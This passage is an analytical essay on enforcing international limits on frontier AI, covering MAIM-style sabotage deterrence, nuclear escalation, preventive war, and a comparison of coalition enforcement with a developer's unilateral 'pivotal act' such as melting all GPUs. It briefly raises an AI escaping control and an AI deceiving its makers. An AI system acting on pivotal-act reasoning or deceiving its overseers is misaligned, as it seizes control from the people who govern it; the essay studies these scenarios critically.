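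A state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage that degrades a training run, then open cyberattacks, and then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. As a last step, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. A rival could back down at each step, and the early steps would show that the threats were serious.

To make this safer, the proposal recommends that governments explain their escalation ladders in advance, discuss red lines with each other, and build data centres far from cities. It also recommends that they avoid hardening their sites in ways that look like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence, and that they open their data centres to checks, such as inspections by AI and devices that verify where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept such checks, which could later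 support an enforceable agreement. They want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until a better regime can replace MAIM.

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. The resemblance is limited because MAIM threatens an attack to prevent something from being built, rather than to retaliate for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison supports the claim that states will attack a project they fear, but it is little evidence of whether they would attack a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

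### Red lines and visibility

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives its author's view, not necessarily the institute's, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to explain the red line beforehand and see when a rival crosses it, and it must be both able and willing to carry out its threat. The threat must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about costs and benefits.

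According to the essay, the red line is the biggest problem. Hendrycks would draw it at a recursion, when thousands of AI systems do research without human help. MIRI objects that by then the rival may be weeks from success. Automation also arrives gradually, because each new model helps researchers a little more than the last, and a model trained to write ordinary software also becomes better at AI research. A rival can therefore advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford likewise contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is clear.

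Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also think vague threats can work. They point out that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example supports their case less than they suggest, because a national blackout would be obvious, whereas a laboratory could hand over its research to AI gradually and in private.

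MIRI would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centres, where outsiders can see what is happening. That would make MAIM much more workable and more like the MIRI draft, with limits that apply long before anyone is close to a superintelligence.

Violations are also difficult to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The proposed remedy is to demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but MIRI points out that this is circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

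The harm from poor visibility depends partly on how rare violations are. Suppose a rival has a forbidden project in one year out of twenty. Intelligence services would detect it 90% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of compliant years. Only 32% of alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had kept the rules. If inspectors cut false alarms to 1% of compliant years, 83% of alarms would be correct.

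In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has promised to act on its suspicions has less freedom to wait for better evidence.

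Sarah Kreps, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks the long period of uncertainty before AI matches people at most tasks is more dangerous than the arrival of such AI. She suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, in effect replies that speed makes companies neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, a ban that holds would prolong the uncertainty, perhaps for decades, unless its inspectors could show each government what the others were doing.

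### Projects that survive sabotage

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects cyberattacks and missiles to delay a project rather than end it. In two tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. These exercises are weak evidence, but their results match the record of attacks on nuclear programmes.

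Delay might not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one that continues until its project is destroyed. Iklé made a similar point about cheats who are no worse off after being caught. Suppose that complying is worth nothing, a project costs 10, and success would be worth 100. If the only penalty is losing the project, rivals need at least a 90% chance of detecting and stopping it to make cheating unattractive. If success is worth 1,000, they need at least a 99% chance.

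The threat of sabotage under MAIM would probably do more to support an agreement that both sides want than to restrain a government determined to win. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, and that cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence are better options. They present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With mutual restraint valued this highly, if sabotage leaves a lone racer with nothing, any chance of sabotage above 25% makes holding back the better reply to a rival that does the same. The 25% figure is only illustrative, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters.

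A determined government could also protect its project. In the same volume as Kreps, Karl Mueller describes how states could avert attacks by hiding and hardening their sites, threatening retaliation, or reassuring their rivals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer resilience, so that nobody expects to gain much by attacking first. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also centres on resilience.

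Protecting data centres from attack might prevent a war, but it would make limits harder to enforce, because the same walls, spare power supplies and scattered sites would protect a forbidden training run. MAIM needs both sides to remain vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both sides vulnerable to nuclear weapons by restricting missile defences. It lasted thirty years, until the United States left in 2002 to build more defences.

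Better algorithms could eventually make the targets too small to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls to somewhere between a third and a sixtieth each year. If a training run now needs 100,000 H100s for four months, the same run two years later would need about 11,000 at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one, not many more than the sixteen that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. No government could rely on finding 28 chips in another country. A recursion would probably speed up algorithmic progress further, so a state that waited for one before acting might see its targets shrink while it prepared. For MAIM to last, governments would also have to restrict research, as the MIRI draft does.

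### Nuclear escalation

Governments have considered attacking a great power's weapons programme before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear sites, and at one point sounded out Moscow about acting together. They decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack the programme, but they did not.

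Attacks on nuclear powers do not always lead to nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed around ten Russian long-range bombers, of types that can carry nuclear missiles, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia had started that war, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If China saw American missiles flying towards its territory, it could not be sure they were aimed only at data centres. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese missiles.

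The rules of MAIM could also encourage each side to hurry. A state that expected an attack might try to finish its superintelligence first, which would give its rival a reason to attack earlier. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think that agreed escalation ladders would slow this rush, and that without them a frightened country might go straight to war. They say Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Even a state with a weak AI programme could therefore be dangerous if it believed that others were about to gain power over it.

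How frightened governments should be depends on whether a superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Kreps and Mueller, thinks it could not. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, with a plan it could never test. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect their controls from outside networks and find other ways to deliver them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also expects that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power.

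If they are right, a country that lost the race could still deter an invasion, and it would have less reason to start a war over a rival's data centre. However, nuclear weapons would also protect a country that violated the limits. Fearon's argument also concerns only what a state could do with an AI it controls, not what a system that escapes control could do. As Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe. A government that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack even if it was mistaken.

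### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *TIME* magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium on large AI training runs, with members willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He wrote that nuclear-armed members should be prepared to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from such runs. The risk he had in mind was that the target or its allies might respond to the bombing with nuclear weapons; he did not propose that members use their own.

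His position follows from his estimate of the danger. If an air strike on a great power had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people, mainly through famine, the expected toll would be 250 million deaths. To save more lives than that in expectation, the strike would have to reduce the chance of everyone's death by just over three percentage points. If the strike had a 50% chance of stopping the project for good, a leader who put the risk of extinction at 10% would attack, and one who put it at 5% would not. If each strike only delayed the project, the risk would grow with repeated strikes, reaching a 40% chance of nuclear war after ten.

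Yudkowsky believes that extinction is far more likely than 10%, so for him the calculation is easy. It would be much harder for a president whose advisers disagreed about the danger. The target would know about the disagreement and might reasonably expect the president to hesitate.

Yudkowsky argued again for a treaty in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, and a critic replied online that powerful states ignore their commitments whenever they like. The critic's main example was the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

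The Budapest Memorandum is weaker evidence about enforcement than it looks, because it provided for hardly any. The United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to consult if questions arose, and to go to the Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. They did not promise to defend Ukraine, so they were not obliged to fight Russia when it broke its word.

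Their response in 2022 is more relevant. They sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, but President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops because he feared that a direct fight with Russia would become a third world war. In terms of the earlier formula, they were willing to raise the penalty, *C*. But Russia's nuclear weapons were a major reason they refused the kind of response that might have raised *s*, the chance of stopping the invasion quickly.

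Defenders of a treaty replied to the critic that nobody thought the war in Ukraine could kill everyone on Earth. They argued that leaders would accept more risk if they believed a superintelligence could. Barnett makes the related argument that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others, though he lists weak enforcement among the ways governments could lose control of AI.

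Barnett's claim has some merit, because a government that gives up a technology worth trillions of dollars has shown that it takes the danger seriously and would not want to make that sacrifice for nothing. But Barnett offers no evidence for the claim, and war with a nuclear power would do a country much more harm than giving up the technology. In the example above, a leader who saw a 5% chance of extinction might gladly sign a treaty and would still be right not to bomb. Governments also sign treaties for other reasons, and China might accept limits mainly because they bound the United States. A president who cared deeply about the danger could also lose office to one who did not.

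Barnett considers a lack of enforcement reversible, since leaders can change their minds after a frightening incident, but he considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. A government might therefore become willing to act only after there was nothing useful left to attack. He also notes that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy between them impossible, let alone mutual inspections. An attack on either country might stop one project but would probably also destroy the agreement it was meant to protect.

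### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Fearon gave the standard explanation of preventive war in 1995. Two governments that know exactly how strong each is and want to avoid fighting may still go to war because one of them cannot make a promise that will hold once it becomes stronger.

Suppose a leading state is about to gain overwhelming power and is in a dispute with a follower over something worth 100. Today the follower would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. A war now is therefore worth an expected 40 to the follower and 20 to the leader. Both would do better if they agreed to split the prize equally and permanently. The leader could offer this, but once it was dominant nobody could make it keep its word. If the follower expects to end up with nothing, it will attack now.

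The follower may be unsure about all of this. If nothing changed, it could use its present strength to bargain for 60. Its decision then depends on how likely the leader is to gain dominance, and how likely the leader would then be to take everything.

| Chance that the leader gains dominance | Chance that it would take everything | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 6 | 40 |
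| 100% | 60% | 24 | 40 |
| 50% | 90% | 33 | 40 |
| 50% | 60% | 42 | 40 |

Nuclear weapons make attacking far less attractive. If a war's damage to each side were 200 instead of 20, attacking would be worth −140 to the follower, which would rather wait and lose everything. It might still attack if its top officials considered foreign domination as bad as nuclear war, or if they expected the leader's AI to kill them anyway.

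### Reassuring a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could change the second column of the table by convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. Patell and Guest think this would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States would gain decisive power. If rivals were uncertain, which is more realistic, partial reassurance might be enough. In the table, too, a drop from 90% to 60% in the chance that the leader would take everything prevents a war only if the follower doubts that the leader will become dominant.

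Public promises are the simplest form of reassurance. A government has some reason to keep them, because breaking one would cost it its reputation. But a country may stop caring about its reputation once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States gained from it. There is also a type shift problem, in which a cautious government gives way to an aggressive one or becomes aggressive as its power grows.

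They therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use AI in this way under any president. Their proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for AI systems' behaviour, using hardware to block certain AI capabilities, and changing how the government decides to use force. Some of their stronger proposals depend on technology that does not exist yet.

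Any such reassurance would need to include American companies, since other countries may not distinguish them from the government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. The US government might find it hard to convince China that it was not involved in a private training run.

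Mazarr would go further by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so he thinks neither country would face a sudden choice between war and defeat. The promise would remove one cause of war, but it would also rule out the use of force that Article XII of the MIRI draft relies on. The two plans could be combined if the promise covered only projects that stayed within agreed limits. A government deciding whether to comply needs to believe both that others will leave it alone if it does and that they will act if it doesn't.

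Promises about how a country would use a superintelligence reassure only those who expect it to remain under control. If American engineers built one and lost control of it, China would be in danger even if America's promises had been sincere. To reassure a government that fears this, the United States would have to show that it was not building one, which means letting Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

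## Whether coalition enforcement differs from a unilateral pivotal act

Years before MIRI drafted its treaty, some AI safety researchers argued that the first developer to build a safe and very powerful AI should use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. An international agreement is meant to make that unnecessary. But a coalition that bombs a data centre is also stopping people by force, so the two approaches might differ only in how many people give the order.

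### What a pivotal act is

These researchers called such a step a pivotal act. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict to stop researchers from calling every useful project pivotal. Curing cancer would not count, because other people would still be building dangerous AI. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of drawing a red ace from 50% to 51% would not.

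Some pivotal acts would not require force. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed so that they can work on AI safety.

In the best-known example, which is much more aggressive, a developer builds self-replicating nanomachines and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI systems run. *Pivotal act*, on Issa Rice's wiki, traces the example to a discussion between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo.

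In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky explained why anyone would consider a unilateral pivotal act. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at all cognitive tasks. GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the leader built only a weak, safe system, the others would carry on, so the leader would have to use its AI for one task big enough to stop them all. He also thought no weak system could do this, because any AI able to stop every rival project would itself be dangerous.

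Yudkowsky said he did not advocate burning all GPUs. He used the example to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and he thought nanomachines that hunted down chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to make safe. In the same essay, he allowed that cooperation could remove the time limit if hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. The MIRI draft is meant to achieve much the same thing by treaty, through limits on chips and research.

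### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued against the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue after someone had built a safe AGI, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. But he did not think it followed that the first developer should destroy its competitors' hardware. The methods he discussed included hacking, tiny robots that find and destroy chips, propaganda campaigns to get competitors shut down, and threats to do any of these.

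Most of his objections concern the years before the act, when a company only intends to carry it out. The company would have to hire people comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Competitors would learn of the plan from people who changed jobs, and would then race harder and take more risks, partly because they feared for their own safety. If the company got a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could intervene. The AI might also be deceiving its makers, who would be using it to invade other people's property all over the world.

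Critch presents these as predictions and gives no examples to support them. They are still plausible, and Tan's model of an AI race supports the prediction about racing, since mutual suspicion in that model increases the incentive to hurry.

He does think humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

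Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, describes how many institutions might share the work. Its example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed different parts. He considers a process safer because it changes the world piece by piece and does not alarm everyone at once.

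Some of Critch's readers thought he was assuming away the problem. One answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, since people who favour a pivotal act usually do so because they doubt anyone could persuade the United Nations to act. Another, in the discussion below his second essay, pointed out that a cautious project may be "safer" in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, without making disaster less likely overall, because its caution may leave someone else free to cause one.

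The incidents of 2026 brought in regulators and courts, as Critch had hoped, but have not yet led to a binding limit on how capable an AI system may be.

### The argument that a coalition does the same thing

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He asked what violence Critch would inflict on countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the weapons. The same questions can be put to the authors of a treaty, including his own colleagues. As an argument against coalition enforcement, they run as follows:

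1. Monitoring does not stop a determined defector.
2. An agreement to limit AI therefore needs a threat of force.
3. The threat must extend to countries that never consented to the limits.
4. Forcing the unwilling to stop was what was wrong with the pivotal act.
5. Coalition enforcement therefore repeats the wrong.

Monitoring alone cannot stop a determined government, as the Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's 9M729 missile showed.

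Whether an agreement needs a threat of force is less clear, because most treaties have none. Governments comply because they would otherwise risk isolation, lost aid, sanctions, frozen assets or a bad reputation, or because the other parties would stop complying too. Yuji Iwasawa, a judge at the International Court of Justice, also lists the work of national legal systems as a way of enforcing international law (Iwasawa (2023), in *Various Means of Enforcement in International Law*).

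Pressures like these would probably be enough for most countries under an AI agreement as well, but not for a government that already had the chips and expected a superintelligence to make it dominant. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says he mentioned air strikes partly because some treaties are never really enforced, and he thinks this one has to be. The agreement would therefore need force in reserve, but only against a handful of states, and only if a single forbidden project could be catastrophic.

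A threat that covered only members would leave a gap. Yudkowsky gives the example of Iceland, where a data centre could produce a superintelligence that killed people everywhere, even if every other country had banned such projects. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would apply a milder form of coercion by denying chips to countries that refused to sign. Those countries could not have a large AI cluster, even one used only for weather forecasts.

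Yudkowsky justifies enforcement against holdouts by asking who bears the risk. If a product endangers only customers who understand the danger, he would leave the decision to them. He would let cities and countries make their own rules for products that harm bystanders, but he thinks a product that could kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. The people at risk from a holdout's project did not consent to it, so the holdout cannot reasonably demand to be left alone. This is a good argument if the danger is as great as he believes. However, a laboratory that planned to melt all GPUs could make the same argument, so it does not show that a coalition is any better than a laboratory acting alone.

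### What was wrong with the pivotal act

The argument's fourth step is wrong, because Critch accepts some force against the unwilling. He wants hardware-destroying devices for emergencies, including one in which an irresponsible nation is building AGI unsafely. He objects to planning a pivotal act because it gives a developer reason to race, distrust everyone and act in haste.

A coalition can enforce limits on AI without building AGI. A laboratory planning a unilateral pivotal act, such as melting the world's GPUs, has to join the race, because it must build a very powerful AI before anyone else does. Coalition members give up the technology they forbid to others, and they can enforce the ban with the spies, aircraft and customs officers they already have.

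A coalition would still frighten people. A holdout that expected an air strike might scatter its chips or try to finish its AI project before it came. Critch expects competitors to react the same way to a threatening laboratory. Any threat creates these risks, and a coalition can reduce them only by making it clear who is safe.

Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from other violence. In a well-run state, a taxpayer knows that paying the tax will keep the police away, and that only a few known authorities may use force. Yudkowsky wants the same for AI. A government, or the head of an AI company, should know exactly what is forbidden and be safe from force if they avoid it.

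He applies this to North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when one side did not understand what the other would fight over. One of his examples is Saddam Hussein, who is thought to have misread the American position before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

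Coalition enforcement differs from melting all GPUs, which would destroy everybody's chips, including those of people who had never tried to build anything dangerous and could do nothing to avoid the loss.

But a predictable rule can still be unjust. Yudkowsky concedes this with the example of a peasant who knows exactly when the lord will take two-thirds of the harvest. Private actors can also enforce predictable rules. A laboratory with a powerful enough AI could announce that it would disable any cluster above a certain size and leave all others alone. People could predict and avoid this enforcement, but most would still object to a company ruling the world in this way.

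His other argument against unlawful violence is that it would not work. If someone attacked one company, its competitors would buy the chips and carry on, and shutting down 5% of AI research would postpone the end only slightly. This is a good argument against attacks by individuals, but not against a pivotal act, which by definition would stop everybody.

A reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but objected to the assumption that states provide it. The reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to rules that the king was breaking. If that is right, American and Chinese enforcement would be lawful in Yudkowsky's sense only while the two governments kept to their own limits.

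Some defenders of pivotal acts would reject the comparison. The original definition classes an act as pivotal because of its effect, so a pivotal act need not be unilateral, and a moratorium that held for long enough would also qualify. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Others reply that any act strong enough to matter would in practice take almost every government by surprise. The defenders are right about the definition, so a coalition's action can be pivotal without being objectionable, and objections have to be about how the coalition acts. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, proposes dropping the term, partly because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

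### Comparing the two

The table compares the standard example of a pivotal act with enforcement under the MIRI draft. As long as the coalition kept to the basic plan, a difference of kind would remain however badly it behaved, but a difference of degree could almost disappear.

| | A laboratory melts all GPUs | A coalition enforces the MIRI draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Its own leaders decide | Governments decide, and any member may act alone | Degree |
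| Consent | Nobody else agrees | Members agree, holdouts do not | Kind for members, none for holdouts |
| Notice | None | Limits and penalties are public | Kind |
| Limits and review | None | The treaty restricts the aims of force, and a council reviews each attack | Degree |
| Means | An AI stronger than anyone else's | Sanctions, sabotage and conventional weapons | Kind |
| Reversibility | Owners could replace the chips, but might not regain control of the AI | Owners can rebuild, and members can repeal the limits | Degree, unless the AI escapes |
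| Effect on rivals | A reason to race or to strike first | A reason to comply, or else to hide and hurry | Degree |

A coalition has to publish its limits, because a threat can't deter a target that hasn't heard it. But a laboratory planning a unilateral pivotal act would have to keep its plan secret, because other governments would try to stop it.

Members' consent matters because a government that had signed would know what it was accepting. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, suggest extending such consent by letting a government authorise others in advance to intervene on its territory. This would not work for a holdout, which has not consented. To a holdout, the coalition is a group of foreigners who have decided what the holdout may build, and their number matters little.

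Deterrence may also become less stable as technology improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could strengthen monitoring inside data centres so much that covert sabotage no longer worked. States could then threaten each other only with missiles. A coalition could no longer start with a covert cyberattack, and its rivals would have more reason to fear a sudden strike.

### Two powers that limit everyone else

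Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, would initially make all the decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by these two countries could bring other potential developers into the agreement or "sufficiently suppress" their AI development.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds a similar problem with who should build advanced AI, where a company or a single country would be making decisions that affect all of humanity. An alliance of several democratically accountable governments would raise fewer concerns. The same reasoning applies to deciding who may not build advanced AI, and a council of the United States and China would not meet that standard.

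Still, the two powers would be bound by the limits they imposed, while a laboratory with the only AGI would not be. In this respect the plan is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and which Indian officials have called nuclear apartheid. It is less fair in who makes the rules, because the two powers could change the thresholds without asking anyone else. For a country such as Brazil or Nigeria, two-power enforcement would be closer to a pivotal act than its supporters admit. The resemblance would weaken as more countries joined the Council, but each new member with a veto would make the Council slower to act.

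### Striking first and facing review later

Article XII lets one member attack on its own evidence. At the moment of the attack, this looks very much like a pivotal act by a state, since one government judges the facts, chooses the target and acts. Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, considers the same problem for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. If the Security Council were deadlocked, the treaty might depend on a strike by whichever state or group felt concerned enough. He calls such a strike "vigilante action" even if most parties welcomed it.

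The article's published limits and later review improve on MAIM, which has no rules. Under MAIM, in the words of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), states simply "act to disable threatening AI projects". Domestic law also lets a police officer shoot before any review, but the officer does not sit on the jury that later hears the case, whereas the United States and China would help judge their own actions.

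Letting any member act alone also makes mistakes more likely, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten members are able to carry out a strike. Each has a 1% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a superintelligence, and a 20% chance of being willing to act against a real one. If their judgements are independent, the number who must agree makes a large difference:

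| Members who must agree | Chance of a mistaken strike each year | Chance of a strike on a real violator |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 89% |
| Two | 0.4% | 62% |
| Six | Almost zero | 0.6% |

Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be 63% if any member could act alone, but only about 4% if a second member had to agree. Real governments share intelligence and can all be wrong together, as several were about Iraq in 2003, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. Requiring a second member to agree still seems worth the delay in most cases, provided the two are not close allies.

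Buchanan and Keohane proposed stronger safeguards for preventive force in general. A government would first have to present its case to the Security Council, and an impartial body would judge the results afterwards, with penalties if the government turned out to be wrong. Steven Lee disputed their argument in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). Whatever the merits of preventive force, a review that can penalise the attacker would do more to separate Article XII from vigilantism than one the attacker can block.

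### A laboratory with UN approval

Suppose a company has built an AGI and the Security Council authorises it to disable every AI chip in the world. The authorisation would be better than anything in the MIRI draft, since all five permanent members would have voted for it or abstained. Almost everything else would resemble the original pivotal act. The company would be using an AI that nobody fully understood, it would be destroying the chips of people who had broken no rule, and afterwards it might hold the only AGI left.

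The timing of the approval matters. If the company built the AGI first and then asked for permission, the Council would be voting under pressure, because everyone would know the company might go ahead anyway, and the years of racing and suspicion that worried Critch would already have happened. If governments had commissioned the tool, kept it under their own control and told the public what it was for, the company would be little more than a contractor. That would be close to what Critch wants, provided the tool did not require an AGI.

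### Enforcement with tools made by advanced AI

A coalition might want better tools than aircraft and inspectors. AI could help find hidden chips, protect monitoring equipment from hackers or break into a violator's computers. One participant in the discussion of Critch's second essay suggested running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AGI projects everywhere and intervene without mass destruction.

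If the coalition used only AI systems that its own limits allowed, little would change. An analyst who searches satellite pictures with an existing model is doing ordinary intelligence work. But if the tools required an AI above the limits, the coalition would have to exempt itself from the ban, and its members would then have reason to compete over who built and controlled the system. Yudkowsky's 2022 warning would also apply, because an AI able to stop every other project is dangerous whoever owns it.

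A government's effort to halt AI development could gradually become a unilateral pivotal act. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends that an American national AI project, if one existed, should change course and work towards a global halt. The report lists as an open question how such a project could convince those in other countries to stop as well. If it threatened them with its own AI, it would be carrying out a pivotal act, even though a government was in charge.

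An international project would have this problem too. Scher and colleagues suggest that a carefully monitored global AI project could be one of the conditions for lifting the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. Members of a coalition that relies on conventional weapons can refuse to send their aircraft, but a coalition with a superhuman AI might not need their help, so their refusal might not stop it.

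### How enforcers could abuse their power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of AI researchers for authoritarian purposes. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is reasonable if the alternative is a race to superintelligence, but it does not show that the draft grants only necessary powers.

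Several of those powers would be easy to abuse. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which would learn a lot about other countries' data centres and could pass commercial secrets to their own companies. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations that seemed likely to do forbidden research. Officials would track where former AI researchers worked, and an authoritarian government could use those records to watch its critics. The body could also redefine which research was restricted in ways that hurt a competitor.

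The draft contains some protections. A country has to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes that number, and it can reject inspectors it does not trust. Members can file complaints about the misuse of force, but holdouts cannot, though they are the countries most likely to need to.

Yudkowsky answers the fear of tyranny by pointing out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, though some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a dictatorship could stop every country from building them. The precedent is encouraging, but an AI ban would probably be more intrusive, because AI chips have many ordinary uses and few people have any use for enriched uranium.

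A coalition could also abuse its power by never lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues propose lifting them once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over many years and broadly agree that their methods work. Both conditions are matters of judgement, so a government that benefited from the limits could always say it was too soon. A member that disagreed could withdraw, though it would risk being attacked if it then tried to build a superintelligence. Countries that never joined the agreement would not have the option of withdrawing.

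The clearest sign of abuse would be an attack on a country that had stayed within the limits. Under Yudkowsky's test, force is lawful only if its targets can avoid it by obeying the rules. The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 could point to its years of obstructing inspectors, although it no longer had the weapons they were looking for. A coalition that wanted to attack a rival could probably find a similar excuse.
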